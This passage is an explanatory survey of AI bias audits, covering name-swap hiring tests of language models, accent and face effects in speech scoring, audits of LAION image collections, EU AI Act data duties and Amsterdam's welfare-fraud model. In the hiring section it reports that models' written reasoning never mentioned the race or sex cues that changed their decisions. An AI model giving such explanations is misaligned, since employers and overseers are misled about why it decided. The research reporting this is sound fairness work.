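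### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

OpenAI replayed real user requests. Most testers write their own requests, which tend to be much simpler than those a company would use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how much this matters. They took 111 real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to invite the applicant to an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

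With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. When the prompt described Meta, Mistral Small's gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

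When the researchers asked these three commercial models to reason before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates (for this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everybody). OpenAI also found that changing "5" to "some" in the request about ECE removed the difference between the names. A tester therefore needs the exact prompt the company will use, and has to repeat the test when somebody edits it. Karvonen and Marks's prompts were only partly realistic, since they typically had no detailed job description.

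Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gap stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted one possible cause, the language about diversity from Meta's careers page. Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, describes another experiment with names and pronouns in which models rated women and people of colour above white men. By contrast, in an earlier University of Washington test, models ranking résumés favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. The studies used different models and tasks, so neither direction is a general rule, and a tester who looks only for discrimination against Black applicants could miss bias in the opposite direction.

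The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o read them, and found no mention of race or sex in any condition where the decisions were biased. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason at length. Its decision changed on 63 résumés when only the sign of race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who checked for bias by reading a sample of such explanations would find only neutral-sounding reasons.

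The researchers looked inside the open models instead. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Subtracting the average activations for one group's names from those for another's gives a direction, u, that corresponds to race or sex. The researchers then moved each activation v to the midpoint between the groups, b, along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

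After this change, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge. The method requires access to a model's internals, which customers of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

### What else a name reveals

Names like Lakisha and Emily can suggest age, social class, religion or nationality as well as race, so a difference between the answers doesn't show which of these caused it. OpenAI used hundreds of names, which keeps one unusual name from deciding the result. But using many names doesn't help if most of the names in one group share a second association, such as poverty.

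Another approach is to change a different signal of the same attribute. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one of broadly similar standing in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured applicants linked to the Black colleges. College can signal prestige as well as race, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the race direction, which they had derived from a separate set of invented examples. This is good evidence that race was involved, so hiding applicants' names may not prevent this kind of bias.

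A name swap also leaves the user's writing unchanged, so it doesn't test for bias based on how the user writes. In research described by the German broadcaster DW, language models read texts in standard German or one of seven dialects and then described the writers. In nearly all tests, they attached stereotypes to dialect speakers, such as being uneducated or needing anger management. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports stereotypes about English dialects too.

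*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) examines hedging, a subtler signal than a name that can reveal a speaker's sex or class. Its 100 pairs of interview questions and answers let testers vary the phrasing while keeping the content equivalent, and models gave hedged answers lower scores. Hedging is harder to vary cleanly than a name because "I think the server failed" is a weaker claim than "the server failed", and an employer might reasonably prefer the second.

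### The same script in different accents

Companies also use AI to score speech. Many of the largest US companies use HireVue, which transcribes and scores applicants' recorded interview answers, according to a researcher quoted in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). *Accent bias* (Schlosser, November 2026) reports on a University of Washington study in which people with different accents read the same script. Google's and OpenAI's models gave lower scores to people with Chinese and Nigerian accents than to those with American and British ones.

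Everybody read the same words, so the content can't explain the gap. But accents are harder to swap than names, because a different speaker also has a different voice and pace, and perhaps a worse microphone. One remedy is to repeat the test with other speakers, as *VIBE* (2026) did with a second set of recordings from 24 people. The models that showed the most accent bias in the first test mostly did so again (a rank correlation of 0.76). Accent mattered most when the models gave advice (an average bias score of 8.25) and least when they reviewed job candidates (1.97).

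In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one version of the speech model Voxtral answered between 78.75% and 80.5% of English multiple-choice questions correctly for American, British and Indian voices of both sexes. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 5.25 points. The type of task may also explain why the speaker made so little difference, since multiple-choice questions leave a model much less room to vary its answer than requests for advice, or the requests for stories given to ChatGPT.

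The way a tester questions the grader can also change the result. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a language model graded advice given to speakers with different accents by comparing two answers at a time. Answers to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of these comparisons, the lowest share for any accent. When the grader compared respectfulness, 88% of the comparisons were ties, so the models were equally polite to everyone but less helpful to some. When the grader instead picked the best and worst answers from larger sets, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

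*Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) keeps the recording the same and changes the speaker's face, which avoids the problem of different voices. In English, most of the commercial models reported a foreign accent when a native speaker's voice was paired with an Asian face. In Korean, the same models rated speakers as more competent when the recording was paired with a face, and ratings rose most for white and Black faces. A company that tests a video-interview system by swapping only the voices would miss both effects.

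## The LAION image collections: auditing training data

A paired test can show that a model treats two names or faces differently, but to find out where it learned to do so, practitioners have to examine the training data. The Brazilian developers checked whether their fairly small datasets were balanced, but an image model may learn from billions of pictures, and most companies keep theirs secret. The main exception is LAION, a German non-profit that publishes very large collections of images from the web. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label nearly 200 million people in one of these collections. It found that simple counts of which words appear with men and with women predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in models trained on this or similar data.

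### How LAION gathered the pictures

Many web pages include a short description of each picture, known as alt text, which screen readers can read aloud to blind users. Search engines use it too, so some sites fill it with keywords. LAION took links to images and their alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and published these without the images.

Much alt text has little to do with the picture, so LAION filtered the pairs with CLIP, a model from OpenAI. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, x and c, and compares their directions:

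similarity = (x · c) ÷ (|x| × |c|)

The closer the result is to 1, the better the caption fits the picture, as measured by CLIP. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) released about 414 million pairs with a similarity of at least 0.3 so that anyone could train models like CLIP from scratch. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for others to build a larger collection. The filter removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

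Researchers have trained many open versions of CLIP on these collections, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still describes LAION as the most common data for training them. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, was trained on parts of LAION-5B. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Midjourney, another image generator, also used LAION.

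### Counting the people

An audit of a collection like this has five steps: count the people, check the captions and labels, measure which words appear with which people, look at what the filters removed, and test whether the patterns reappear in a trained model.

LAION does not record who is in a picture, so Girrbach and colleagues ran software that draws a box around each person in LAION-400M. They discarded boxes under 30 pixels wide or high. Three existing models then labelled samples of the boxes by apparent sex and race. The researchers trained two classifiers on the examples where the models agreed, and used these classifiers to label everyone else.

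The classifiers labelled 42% of the people as men and 35% as women, or about 55% men if the unclear cases are left out. About 28% appeared white, four times as many as appeared Black, the next largest group. More than half received no racial label because the picture showed too little to judge by, so white people make up well over half of those who were given one.

These counts are hard to interpret without a population to compare them with. Women are about half of the world's population, so 45% is a little low. White people's share is much higher than it is in the world's population, but fairly close to what it is in the US population. An auditor has to decide whom the model is meant to serve before calling either count unbalanced.

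### Checking the captions

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined LAION-400M soon after its release. In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), they report that typing ordinary words such as "Latina", "aunty" and "Nigerian" into the search tool that came with it returned pornographic images.

The search tool might have caused this, so they also searched the captions directly. They found 37,769 captions that contained "Latina", and in 28% of these, the caption or web address also contained a term from a short list of sexual words. The share was 34% for "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, and 16% for "nun".

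The images the researchers saw clearly show that there was a problem, but the percentages are rough. The list of sexual words included "hot" and "adult". If the search also matched parts of words, "hot" would have matched every web address containing "photo". The researchers also gave no figures for comparison words such as "woman" or "French". Anyone repeating the check should include such figures and read a random sample of the matches.

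Of the 10,658 "Latina" pairs that matched the word list, LAION's own automatic safety flag marked only 918 as unsafe and 4,013 as unlikely to be unsafe. Either the flag missed a lot of pornography or the word list caught a lot of harmless pictures, or probably both.

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) applied a hate-speech classifier to 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. The share it flagged was below 1% in both but nearly 12% higher in the larger collection, perhaps partly because of that collection's looser CLIP threshold. At rates of roughly 0.6% and 0.7%, LAION-400M would contain about 2.5 million hateful captions and the English part of LAION-5B about 16 million. The classifier's scores are open to dispute, since it gave a high hate score to a headline about government spending on "illegal immigrants" that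 some readers would call ordinary partisan politics.

### Which words go with which people

Co-occurrence is how often two things appear together, such as a word in the caption and a woman in the picture. To measure it, an auditor compares the images whose captions contain the word with the whole collection. The counts in this example are invented and cover only images that show just men or just women.

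| Images | Men | Women | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 550,000 | 450,000 | 55% | 45% |
| Caption contains "doctor" | 715 | 285 | 71.5% | 28.5% |

over-representation = (share in images with the word ÷ share in the whole collection) − 1

This is 71.5 ÷ 55 − 1, or +30%, for men and 28.5 ÷ 45 − 1, or −37%, for women. An auditor who assumed that the collection was half male would get +43% for men and attribute all of that surplus to the word "doctor", although part of it exists throughout the data.

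Girrbach and colleagues made this calculation for 63 words related to crime.

| Group, as labelled by the classifier | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |

Small groups can have much larger percentage changes than big ones. A group that goes from 2% of images to 6% has grown by 200%, but if men start at 55%, their share can grow by at most 82%. The 22% fall for white people amounts to more than 10 percentage points because the group is so large, even though it looks small beside an increase of 206%.

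The figures also don't show that the people in the pictures are the ones accused of crimes. A photograph captioned "arrest" may show the police officer, and one captioned "homicide" may show the victim's family. The list also includes "battery", which on the web more often means a power source than an assault. But these ambiguities would have to affect the groups very unequally to produce a change as large as +206%. An auditor could settle this by reading a few hundred captions from each group and noting who is said to have committed the crime.

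The researchers also looked for themes without choosing the words in advance. They had a model describe each person, sorted the descriptions into topics and measured how strongly each topic went with each group:

PMI = log [P(group and topic) ÷ (P(group) × P(topic))]

This is the logarithm of the ratio in the "doctor" example, so for men and "doctor" it would be log 1.3, or about 0.26. Topics with high values included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, poverty and hunger for Black women, and beauty pageants and pregnancy for white women.

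### Errors in the labels

All these results depend on labels that a machine assigned by appearance. Two people checked 648 of the images, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On race, the classifier's average agreement with the two people was 0.64, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.65. The classifier was therefore about as good as a person at this task, but people disagree a lot about somebody's race from a photograph, and nobody asked the people in the pictures what their race was. On sex, the classifier never confused a man with a woman in the check, though it sometimes guessed from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

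Even a small error rate can distort the results for a small group. Suppose a sample contains 500 white people and 20 Middle Eastern people. If the classifier labels all the Middle Eastern people correctly but mistakes 4% of the white people for Middle Eastern, the "Middle Eastern" group has 40 people, half of them white. If the mistakes are random, they make the group look more like everybody else and hide part of any real association with crime words.

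The racial classifier's mistakes may not be random. Girrbach and colleagues found its training examples by searching captions for words linked to each group, such as country names, so it may have learned to recognise clothing and settings as well as faces. If it tends to label a man with a rifle in a desert as Middle Eastern, it will exaggerate the link between Middle Eastern people and weapons. Meta's estimates of race from addresses had a similar weakness, because their errors depended on something that also affected the result.

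### Equal numbers, unequal captions

Including equal numbers of men and women would not remove the associations. Suppose a collection has 10,000 pictures of men and 10,000 of women, and that 90 of the 100 pictures captioned "boss" show men, while 90 of the 100 captioned "assistant" show women. Counting the men and women would reveal no imbalance, but both words would have an over-representation of 80% for one sex.

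Adding images of an underrepresented group can make a dataset worse. A developer who collected more images of Latina women for LAION-400M from the same websites would probably add more pornography as well. Developers who reweight data to remove a bias, as Amsterdam did for its welfare-fraud model, also have to decide which association to correct.

### What the filters removed

A finished collection contains no trace of the pictures its makers rejected. To get data from before and after filtering, *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) used DataComp, whose unfiltered data are public, and applied a CLIP filter that kept the best-matching 30% of 12.8 million image-text pairs.

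A sample of about 11,000 images with a single face had 142 images of men for every 100 of women before filtering and 164 afterwards. The filter kept roughly 29% of the images of men and 25% of the images of women. It also rejected captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" more often than captions with other identity words.

The filter kept a larger share of pictures of people it associated with Black faces than of people it associated with white faces, so it did not work against every minority. The results also don't prove that it rejected pictures because of who was in them. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careless captions, and a filter is supposed to remove carelessly captioned pictures.

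LAION used the same kind of filter, so its collections may have changed in similar ways, but Hong and colleagues did not test them. Open versions of CLIP learn from pictures that OpenAI's CLIP selected, so they inherit some of its biases even though they were not trained on the data used to train it.

### From the data to the model

To find out whether patterns in the data reappear in models, Girrbach and colleagues collected words for jobs, roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". They used about 2,600 that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they calculated the share of women among the images that showed only women or only men.

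They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated each word with women:

d = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of all the similarities

For Stable Diffusion, they requested "a picture of a sailor" and so on, aiming for 100 usable images per word, and counted the women.

The next step was to draw the straight line that best predicts a model's bias from the data. R² measures how well it does:

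R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average)

An R² of 0 means the line predicts no better than guessing the average for every word, and an R² of 1 means every prediction is exact. For CLIP, R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which pictures of men and women the researchers used. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63.

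This is strong evidence that the training data matter. Previously, researchers mostly had to compare models with substitutes for the training data, such as US employment statistics. But the 60–70% is a share of the variation between words. It doesn't mean that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias, or that the model just copies the data. Suppose women appear in 30%, 50% and 70% of the training images for three jobs, and in 10%, 50% and 90% of the images that a model generates. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 1, even though the model exaggerates the imbalance in two of the jobs.

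Several things could account for the remaining 30–40%. A word may pick up an association indirectly. If "surgeon" often appears in captions with "golf", and "golf" with men, the model may associate "surgeon" more strongly with men. The model's design and training may also amplify some patterns. The shape of the relationship explains little, because curved lines fitted only one to three percentage points better than straight ones. Wrong labels in the data would also lower R². Stable Diffusion adds another complication, because these early versions interpreted prompts with part of OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on data that OpenAI has never released.

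The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The figures for crime words are therefore evidence only about the captions. Whether those captions make models associate Middle Eastern or Black people with crime remains unproven. Training the same model twice, once with those captions and once without, would test this directly but is expensive.

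### The same data with opposite results

An imbalance in the data can affect two models very differently. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 versions of CLIP trained on either LAION-400M or the 2 billion English image-text pairs in LAION-5B. Each model had to label 597 portraits of people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts, choosing from eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table gives the percentage of portraits that two of the model designs labelled "criminal".

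| People in the portraits | Smaller model, 400 million pairs | Smaller model, 2 billion pairs | Larger model, 400 million pairs | Larger model, 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99% | 80% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino men | 98% | 51% | 2% | 71% |
| White men | 89% | 33% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian men | 89% | 10% | 0% | 29% |
| Black women | 81% | 8% | 21% | 41% |
| White women | 9% | 1% | 2% | 23% |

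With more data, the smaller model used the label less for every group and the larger model used it more. An auditor couldn't have predicted from the two collections alone whether a model would use the label more or less. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other choices, such as the length of training, probably affected the results too.

The gap between Black and white men followed a different pattern from the rates. It grew from 10 to 46 percentage points in the smaller model and from 4 to 16 in the larger one, but shrank slightly in a third design, from 26 to 23.

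The rates are weak evidence of how such models behave in normal use. People rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so that label may score as a poor match, which leaves only insults for the model to choose from. Birhane and colleagues warn that a different set of labels could easily reverse the results. But the eight labels were the same for every group, so the differences between groups are still a reason for concern.

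Removing information from the data doesn't guarantee a fair model either. *DataComp* (2023) describes models trained on pictures with blurred faces. When tested on unblurred faces, these models still misclassified 17–21% of Black, Southeast Asian and East Asian men as women. An audit of training data can suggest what to test for, but practitioners still have to test the model.

### Datasheets

Much of this work would be easier if the makers of a dataset wrote down what is in it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions. The questions cover why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Some are about which groups of people appear in it and in what proportions.

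The idea has spread, but the documentation is often sparse. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 7,433 dataset cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face. These cards are a shorter kind of datasheet, and their section on considerations for using the data, where a warning about bias belongs, had the least content.

A datasheet also doesn't restrict how people use the data. LAION-5B came with one, and Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the collection only for academic research. As Hong and colleagues point out, developers still used it to train image generators that have tens of millions of users. Makers can also document only what they know, so LAION could not have stated how many women were in its pictures before somebody labelled the pictures.

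### Who can see the data

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Stanford Internet Observatory, 2023) showed that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the collection on 19 December. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) announced a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs on 30 August 2024. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, though many of these links were probably dead. It had also removed millions of other pairs that its filters flagged as suspicious. Users now have to give their affiliation and agree to conditions.

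The withdrawal was justified, but it left outsiders without an official copy of the data for eight months while models trained on it stayed in use. The revision dealt with illegal and private material, so it didn't correct the imbalances between groups. Because LAION publishes links to pictures, its collections also shrink as websites remove them. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy downloaded in September 2022 that had about 91% of the original LAION-400M.

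LAION argues, fairly, that openness made the problem discoverable. OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs used to train the original CLIP. As of 2024, LAION listed GPT, Claude and Gemini among the models whose makers did not disclose their data, along with Llama, Mistral and Gemma, which anyone can download. The published audits of training data therefore mostly concern open collections, and nobody outside the companies can say whether the closed ones are better or worse. A customer can still run paired tests on a closed model, but can't trace a bias to the pictures that caused it.

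### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Spain's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025).

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources. For material collected from the web, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. Providers don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, and they give the total size only as one of three very broad ranges.

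The Commission hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data are. A list of websites isn't enough to count the women in the pictures or read the captions. Naming a public dataset is more useful, because a customer who sees LAION-5B in a summary can look up the existing audits and test the model for the same patterns. Providers need only give a general description of private datasets that aren't publicly known.

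The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

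The Act's data-governance duties come much closer to requiring an audit. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must examine their training data for biases likely to cause discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and correct them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. The Digital Omnibus postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

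A general image generator doesn't usually count as high-risk, so these duties won't apply to most models trained on collections like LAION's. Where the duties do apply, providers must keep records of the examination for regulators but don't have to let outside researchers see the data.

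## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: from corrected training data to live use

Amsterdam, unusually for a government, let outsiders test Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city compared the model's flags with the judgement of human experts and its mistakes between groups, and reweighted the training data to correct a bias against people without a Western nationality. The correction worked on past applications. But when the city tried the model on new applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women more often than men, and the city abandoned it.

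Reporters from three news organisations published an investigation of the project in June 2025. Most of the figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and most of the interviews from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The reporters saw no sign that the city had altered the numbers, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it reran parts of its analysis.

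### What the model did

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payment may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, gave the reporters.

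The city wanted Smart Check to do the initial review in place of caseworkers. It was meant to refer fewer people to investigators and to be correct about more of those it referred. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid must repay the excess. The city expected to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and to save €2.4 million a year.

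Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The model flagged every application with a score above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy", a label that covered honest mistakes as well as fraud.

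The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city admitted that its staff had some freedom in applying the label.

### The first version

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year, between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Human experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city then compared groups by their false positive share:

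false positive share = people wrongly flagged ÷ everybody in the group

The false positive rate has the same numerator as the false positive share, but its denominator includes only people who should not be flagged. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

By this measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The table gives four measures that Lighthouse Reports calculated for the first version. It includes precision, the share of flags that are correct, instead of the share that are wrong.

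| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 60.4% |

The false positive rate was 70% higher for non-Dutch people, a much larger gap than the city's own measure showed. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch people in the sample merited investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. That left fewer non-Dutch people whom the model could wrongly flag, which kept their false positive share down. But precision was lower for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong.

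The city ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, which was the opposite of the model's bias.

Comparing people by nationality could also have missed a bias against Dutch people from ethnic minorities. A child of Moroccan immigrants who has only Dutch nationality, for example, counts as Dutch.

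### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias by giving some of the past investigations more influence than others during training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula, which comes from Kamiran and Calders:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) ÷ share of cases with both

Suppose the data contain 1,000 investigations, 200 of non-Western nationals and 800 of Western nationals, and half of all cases are labeled investigation-worthy. If the label were unrelated to nationality, half of each group would have it.

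| Group and label | Actual cases | Cases if the label were unrelated to nationality | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 120 | 100 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 80 | 100 | 1.25 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 380 | 400 | 1.05 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 420 | 400 | 0.95 |

Each non-Western case with the label now counts for less than one case, and each without it counts for more. The weighted data no longer contain any link between nationality and the label. The city also gave labelled non-Western cases less weight and unlabelled ones more, though it may have used a different formula. The city needed people's nationality to calculate the weights, but the model still did not use it.

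Whether reweighting makes a model fairer depends on why the training data linked having a non-Western background to being labelled worth investigating. If caseworkers had wrongly given many non-Western people that label, the weights would correct an error. If the labels were accurate, the weights would make the model underestimate the risk of fraud in one group and overestimate it in the other.

Ionescu and colleagues tested reweighting on 3,000 rounds of simulated data with accurate labels. When the group with the higher true rate made up 20% of the data, reweighting raised its false negative rate from 31% to 37%. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from missing more real cases in this group, and overall accuracy barely changed. Reweighting pulls both groups towards the overall average, which is closer to the larger group's rate, so small groups are affected most.

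When a fraud check misses a case, the person avoids an investigation, at least for now. The people harmed by reweighting are therefore honest members of the other group, whom the model flags more often.

### The test on past applications

After the city reweighted the training data, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, a machine-translated entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

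However, reweighting substantially widened the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city had not looked at parenthood in its own bias analysis, and it had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained.

### The live pilot

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications between spring and late summer 2023, though accounts of the dates differ slightly. A flag could now lead to a real investigation if an employee confirmed that the application deserved one. Another employee made the final decision on the benefit.

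| Stage | Nationality group more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted version, past applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted version, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and Lighthouse Reports found that its flags were hardly more likely to be right. But a page about the project on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters' account of the model's performance is more convincing because it rests on totals from the pilot, and the project manager's doubts about the model are also on record. The page may be right,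 though, that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. Women would be 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but that would amount to only 88 women and 72 men. The significance test used on the pymetrics hiring models gives a z of about 1.3, so this gap could easily be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 22% of the women and 18% of the men, z would be 2.0, just enough to count as significant.

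### Why the pattern changed

Several things changed between the test and the pilot, and no published analysis separates them completely.

The best-supported explanation is that the model flagged too many applications. More than half the cases in its training data were worth investigating, but such cases were far rarer among ordinary applicants. Suppose a model flags 60% of the applications worth investigating and 10% of the rest. If half of all applications are worth investigating, 86% of its flags are correct, but if only 7% are, the same model's flags are correct 31% of the time. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for live use and that the city could easily have raised it.

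A low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed, but reweighting may have contributed to the reversal for nationality. It lowers the scores of people who resemble the non-Western cases in the training data and raises the scores of those who resemble the Western ones. If the two groups' true rates differed less among the new applicants than among the past investigations, the correction would have been too large. In one of Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, reweighting turned a decision tree's 0.3-percentage-point gap in false negative rates into a 4.3-point gap in the opposite direction. Unlike the simulated models, Amsterdam's did not have group membership as an input, so its behaviour was harder to predict.

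Reweighting is a poor explanation for the reversal between men and women, because the city had not reweighted by sex and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often on past applications. Something else must have changed by the time of the pilot, perhaps the mix of applicants or the way staff judged their applications. Experts in the earlier test knew that their decisions would not affect applicants. Once decisions had consequences in the pilot, the use of a subjective label like "investigation-worthy" could easily have shifted. Chance may also explain some of the reversal.

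The city could have narrowed down these explanations by running the unweighted model on the pilot applications and having the same experts judge applications sampled from both periods without knowing which period each came from.

### People whom nobody investigated

An investigation can reveal that a flag was wrong, but usually nobody checks for errors in an application that neither the model nor a caseworker flagged. For these applicants, the "truth" in the city's data was the caseworkers' judgment that no investigation was needed.

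The city could calculate the selection rate without any investigations, and the false positive share and precision by investigating only the people the model flagged. To calculate the false positive and false negative rates, it would also need to know the true outcomes for everyone else. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, concludes that neither rate can be estimated reliably without further assumptions when outcomes are known only for people who were investigated. The false positive rates in the table for the first version are therefore less reliable than the other figures.

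The same gap in the records can bias a model. In this invented example, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 100 in each group have made a serious error. Caseworkers investigate 150 Dutch applicants, some on thin evidence, and find errors in 70 cases (47%). They investigate 120 non-Dutch applicants and find errors in 72 cases (60%). A model trained on the records of these investigations would rate people who resemble the non-Dutch applicants as riskier, although both groups have the same true error rate and the caseworkers wrongly investigated more Dutch people.

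Amsterdam's results fit this example well, since its caseworkers and its first model were biased in opposite directions, but they don't prove that the same thing happened there. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city says it consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could wrongly learn that this group commits more fraud. This is a more familiar problem, and both could exist in the same data.

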